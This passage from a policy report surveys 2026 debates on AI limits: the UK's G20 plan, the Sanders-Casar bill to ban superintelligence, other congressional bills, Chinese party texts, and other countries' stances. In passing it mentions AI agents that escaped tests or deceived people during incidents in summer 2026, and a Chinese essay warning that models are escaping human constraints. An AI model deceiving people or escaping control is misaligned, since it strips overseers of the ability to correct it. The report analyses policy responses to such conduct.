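The AI Security Institute still depended on companies' goodwill, and the government still had no power to stop a dangerous model. Burnham's principles set no level of risk at which a developer should stop, and none dealt specifically with weapons or nuclear command. The government's position on a moratorium, the peers' original question, had hardly changed.

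The government never formally made its action depend on what the United States and China did. Ministers gave other reasons for delay, chiefly growth, innovation and uncertainty about where to regulate, and those reasons would still apply if both countries signed a treaty.

### The G20 plan

The United States will hand over the G20 presidency to Britain at the Miami summit in December 2026. Burnham described his principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", borrowing Trump's word, and said Britain did not claim to have the one approach everybody must adopt. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026) reports that the intended result is a Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. It also reports plans for cyber security reviews and legislation at home.

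The G20 has some advantages for this work. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, so it is much smaller than the UN but includes nearly all the major powers. Trump and Xi both have reasons to attend its summits. However, Israel and Pakistan are not members, which limits its value for addressing autonomous weapons and nuclear command. Taiwan and the Netherlands are not members either, and a limit on compute would need their cooperation.

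The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken or block any text, as Russia did with the mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The text would normally be a political declaration, and the G20 has no treaty of its own to enforce. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the United States and China on board. This is right for any limit on the most capable models but less true of incident reporting, where a British rule could cover DeepMind from the start and other countries could copy it.

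A compact would probably differ from the committee's convention. Leaders could agree on a page of principles at one summit, but a binding convention would need negotiators, legal definitions and ratification by national parliaments. The Council of Europe's convention is still not in force more than two years after signature. A binding convention in 2027 is therefore unlikely, but Britain could use the year to agree on a reporting standard and begin negotiations on the rest.

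Britain would have a stronger case if it had already passed some of these rules. Without needing other countries' consent, it could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models and require developers in Britain to report serious incidents. Other governments could then see what the rules cost and whether companies left. If Burnham hosts his summit without such a law, he will be asking the United States and China to accept checks that Britain has not yet imposed on its own developers.

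## How Washington, Beijing and other capitals have argued it

Whether the United States and China would accept checks like these depends partly on arguments inside each country. Members of Congress argue in public and can vote against the president. Chinese officials and scholars also disagree among themselves, but the Communist Party decides how much of this disagreement to allow in print.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

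On 23 September 2026, the day Xi's state visit to Washington began, two American lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing Democrats. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause work on other advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe how the pause would work:

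1. Developers would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.
2. The new department would hire staff and write safety rules, with advice from a board of experts. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and its rules were clear.
3. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before starting development.
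4. The department would have to approve each system before the company released it to the public.

The threshold is ten times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty, but the pause would still stop nearly every successor to today's leading models. On the assumptions used earlier for a larger run, about 2,900 H100 chips could reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days and would draw 4 MW. Satellites could easily miss a site that small. American regulators could use company records and court orders, so a domestic limit would be much easier to enforce than one abroad.

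The compute limit would soon be out of date, though, because better methods would let developers match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations while staying under the limit. The ban on superintelligence would still apply, because it depends on what a system can do.

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had some trouble defining superintelligence. The summary they released in early September included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A lawyer could argue that models already on sale fit that description. Stan reports that the bill itself covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, a stricter definition that still leaves room for dispute. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

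Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, change their own functions or help someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Some of the agents in the incidents of summer 2026 may already have had one or more of these abilities. A court would have to decide how much deception would bring a system under the ban.

Nobody knows how long the pause would last. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies. A department of AI would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulated, and a Senate that disliked the bill could delay confirming its leaders. By Raschka's estimate, even a three-month pause would use up the whole American lead.

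The bill would not make any of this depend on China. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls as ways to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Roll Call reports that the new department would pursue the agreements with the State Department. Miotti's plan follows the same order.

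### Answers to the question about China

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other ...".

This is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't deal with China. An American regulator can ban a dangerous drug without waiting for other countries, because a drug sold only in China does little harm to Americans. A superintelligence built in China could harm them as much as one built in California. Casar's comparison works better for risks that a company creates at home, such as an agent that escapes from an American test.

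Sanders told the Associated Press that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require the United States and China to cooperate (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). He said Ronald Reagan "was smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev", and he thought Americans could do the same again.

The comparison supports the bill's call for international agreements better than its call for a domestic pause. Reagan rejected a freeze on nuclear weapons, and NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe four years before he and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. Gorbachev unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but the United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

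A later one-sided step worked much better. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By then the Cold War was nearly over and neither army had much use for these weapons. Stopping first has a mixed record, and it has worked best with weapons that had lost much of their value, whereas advanced AI is still gaining value.

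On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, called for "an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would go further than the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to that week, which has no inspectors. Khanna did not say whether inspectors would visit data centres, which they could do now, or examine military software, which would be much harder.

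Calls for a deal also came from outside the left. In an early September *Washington Examiner* op-ed, "Tech insiders are building bunkers", Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, urged Trump to reach an agreement with Xi and end a "reckless competition". When the Sanders-Casar bill appeared three weeks later, he praised its sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He supported a deal between the two countries, but not an American ban ahead of one.

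In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office had also cited conditional offers from AI company leaders. These were Hassabis's January answer about a pause and a February statement by Amodei, who was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Neither man had offered to stop first, so their statements only weakly support a bill that would make American companies do so.

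### Republican and industry replies

On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "we cannot have a moratorium" because "then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also said that companies worried about the technology could slow down on their own.

The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink the American lead as fast as a compulsory one. Johnson could reply that companies can speed up again as soon as a Chinese rival gets close, while Congress might need months to repeal a law. But each company also has American competitors, and a promise to slow down has little effect if any of them can break it.

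Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, said that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). He warned that a ban would sacrifice visible medical, scientific and economic benefits to guard against mostly speculative dangers. He argued that if China gained a decisive lead, the United States would be weaker and the dangers would remain. He wanted safety research and testing to proceed alongside development.

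Castro is probably right that an American law alone would not stop Chinese developers. Whether the law would still reduce the danger depends on how much risk a second racer adds, as in the worked example. Castro's argument works if China alone would create nearly as much risk as both countries together. The incidents of summer 2026 made it clear that American developers add some risk of their own, although nobody can reliably estimate how much.

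Cappelletti reports that several current employees of those companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Cappelletti still thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Limits on China come more easily

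Congress agrees more easily on limiting China than on limiting American developers. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, much as it can block arms sales. Lawfare reports that a Republican committee chairman led the effort and that the White House's AI adviser criticised it.

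In the spring, the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) announced a Senate version. Banks, a Republican, said the United States was in "an AI arms race" that would determine who had military superiority. His co-sponsors included the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren.

Members of both parties used similar language in hearings. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports on a June hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the United States must not let China gain a technological edge. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that millions more American chips were going to China. MeriTalk reported that Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, told a House hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably "set the rules for the rest of the world".

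Torres's argument makes it very hard to accept a limit that China does not share. Export controls avoid this problem because they don't need China's consent and don't take models away from American companies. They can also support a later agreement by making it harder for a country that stays out to catch up. But a government that sees the controls only as a way to win has less reason to offer to lift them in exchange for inspections.

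In an August 2026 letter, five Democratic senators used competition with China to argue for rules at home (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). They supported keeping the American lead but warned that case-by-case regulation was not enough to address the cyber security risks of frontier AI. They argued that without a consistent policy for American models, customers might move to foreign ones, including Chinese ones. This is plausible for a bank that wants to know its supplier's model will still be legal next year, but a customer who mainly wants a cheap model may not care.

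In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on new data centers that included a condition for other countries. The bill Sanders introduced on 25 March, U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. According to Converge Digest, it would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. The United States would stop building first and press other countries on its own, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members put similar pressure on outsiders as a group.

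### Testing bills and the next Congress

Several less ambitious bills would apply at home without waiting for anyone. Roll Call describes three that have sponsors from both parties:

- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which has cost it support among some safety campaigners and Democrats.
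- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control.
- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

As their sponsors and Roll Call describe them, none of these bills makes an American limit depend on China adopting one. In Congress, the condition that China participate appears mostly in speeches, as a reason to reject a bill. That makes it hard to satisfy. Johnson's objection, for example, leaves open what China would have to do. If a bill listed the requirements, Chinese officials would know what to offer and American voters could see whether they had offered it.

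On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate hearing at which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, proposed two domestic measures. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) called for much more transparency about incidents, because OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several and had given it six days on the premises. He also wanted companies to use less compute to automate AI research. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used about half of their compute for this, and suggested they cut it to about 10% and use the rest for safety research and serving customers.

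Kokotajlo did not mention China in his spoken testimony, although his group's *Plan A* calls for a verified slowdown in both the United States and China. Under his proposal to shift compute, American companies would keep their chips and their income but improve their models more slowly, so a Chinese competitor might gain on them. He suggested checking whether companies had really slowed down by seeing if the trend of progress towards automated research bent downwards at OpenAI and Anthropic. A foreign government could use the same test only if it could trust the published figures.

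Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December. Any that do not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. By early December members had also formed a bipartisan AI caucus, and Sanders was again asking for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. A majority that large must include people who want very different rules, so the poll does not show that voters would accept a pause while China continued.

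### The debate inside China

Neither Johnson nor Castro gave evidence of what China's leaders want. Chinese texts provide some, though it is hard to interpret.

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

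The Party's own journal first carried such a warning in 2026, but the idea had already appeared in China. In September 2024 the national committee for cyber security standards published a framework that listed, among future risks, AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. In October 2025 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed an international statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed on how to develop it safely.

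Xi has usually discussed safety and competition together. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for faster work on AI laws and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. He also told officials to focus on mastering advanced chips and basic software, and he did not withdraw that instruction in his later statements about keeping AI under human control, including the one in Shenzhen. An American official and a Chinese official could each quote half of the April speech accurately and reach opposite conclusions about China's intentions.

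China's AI legislation has moved slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Given the earlier delays, this promise is weak evidence of when a law will arrive.

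The phrase "whole life cycle" could still matter, because standards that covered training and testing could fill a gap in existing rules. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in China and exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test. British regulation, which applies at the point of use, would largely not cover it either.

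China adopted its 2023 AI rules without waiting for the United States, so its government is willing to restrain its own companies when it sees a reason. But those rules mostly cover what chatbots tell the public, which the Party has always wanted to control. They show much less about whether the government would hold back a model that could help China's army or economy.

### What a Chinese text can show

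The Qiushi essay shows foreign readers what the Party is willing to let its officials read. The editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival if the leadership considered the subject foolish. Officials who want stricter rules can now quote the essay in their own reports, and Chinese scientists can discuss the danger with less fear of causing offense.

But the essay isn't binding. Because it is about global governance, it also helps China argue for new international institutions in which it would have more influence. An American negotiator can't tell from the essay alone whether China truly fears superintelligence or hopes to slow down a rival that is ahead, since a government with either motive might publish it.

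Laws and spending are better evidence, because a government gives something up when it commits to them. A decision by Chinese regulators to delay a leading company's model over fears of losing control would reveal more than a speech, as would an offer to let American inspectors into a particular data centre. Evidence about military plans is harder to find, because civilian agencies wrote the framework and the legislative plans, while the armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission.

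American texts need the same caution. Trump called the existential danger a hoax in the same month that his government agreed to set up an incident channel with China. A Chinese analyst would have had to read both his posts and the agreement to learn that the channel was planned and that support for limits in Washington is weaker than the agreement alone suggests.

### Canada and the European Union

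Canada and the European Union have less to lose by acting first, since few of their companies compete for the lead in frontier AI. In June 2026 more than 30 Canadian lawmakers, about one in fifteen members of the two houses of Parliament, backed a campaign for an AI treaty. That was slightly larger than the share of British lawmakers who signed the September letter, though neither action committed a government to anything.

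The Canadian government signed the Paris Call in November without waiting for Washington, its closest ally. It has been less willing to pass laws. A bill to regulate the riskier uses of AI lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. American opposition does not explain this caution well, because the bill had already been stalled for more than two years by then.

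The European Union has gone furthest in binding frontier developers without American or Chinese agreement. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders-Casar bill uses the same figure, but the Act's consequences are much milder. The developer may continue training but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. American companies have to comply if they want European customers.

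The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In September 2018 the European Parliament voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to ask EU governments to work towards negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The governments were free to ignore the request because defence remains mainly a national responsibility.

In July 2018 Belgium's parliament adopted a resolution asking the government to support an international ban on "killer robots" and to make sure that Belgian forces never used them. The government could meet the second request without any other country's agreement. Belgium was later one of the seven countries that led the push for a binding protocol in Geneva in November 2026. It gives up less by accepting such limits than Poland or Finland would, because it has NATO allies between it and Russia.

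### Russia, India and Japan

Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, nine years before Trump adopted a similar slogan. Putin added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge. Russia has since fallen well behind the United States and China in frontier models, so a limit on those models would hurt it relatively little. It needs autonomous weapons more than frontier models in its war against Ukraine, and it has resisted limits on them.

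India's government told parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 kept this approach. They were based on existing laws and called for innovation over restraint, other things being equal. India's preference for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for weapons talks is understandable, since its two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, also take part.

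Japan has promised more about weapons than about frontier models. Its 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology and contains no penalties for developers. But Japan has said that it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that work without any human involvement, and in June 2025 its defence ministry issued guidelines for reviewing AI in new equipment. Japan did not ask China or Russia to make the same promise first. The American commitment to defend Japan probably makes it easier to go without that condition.

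| Country or body | Position taken | Condition attached | Latest official step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, government | Keep the lead; no binding global limits | Talks must not slow American developers | Summit in Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| United States, Sanders-Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | None; agreements would follow | Introduced in September 2026 |
| China | Keep AI under human control and develop it quickly | A UN role and an equal right to develop AI | Promise to speed up legislation and summit in Shenzhen, November 2026 |
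| United Kingdom | Common principles through the G20 | None formally | Burnham's four principles, November 2026 |
| Canada | Shared testing and disclosure | None for the Paris Call | Signed the Paris Call, November 2026 |
| European Union | Binding duties for developers; Parliament wants a ban on autonomous weapons | None for access to its market; defence excluded | Ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention |
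| Belgium | Ban autonomous weapons | None for its own forces | Pushed for a binding protocol, November 2026 |
| Russia | Existing law is enough for autonomous weapons | Consensus, including its own consent | Opposed a mandate to negotiate, November 2026 |
| India | Existing laws at home; weapons talks in the CCW | Consensus among the CCW's parties | Hosted the New Delhi summit, February 2026 |
| Japan | Promote AI; no lethal weapons without human involvement | None for its own weapons | Joined the Paris Call, November 2026 |
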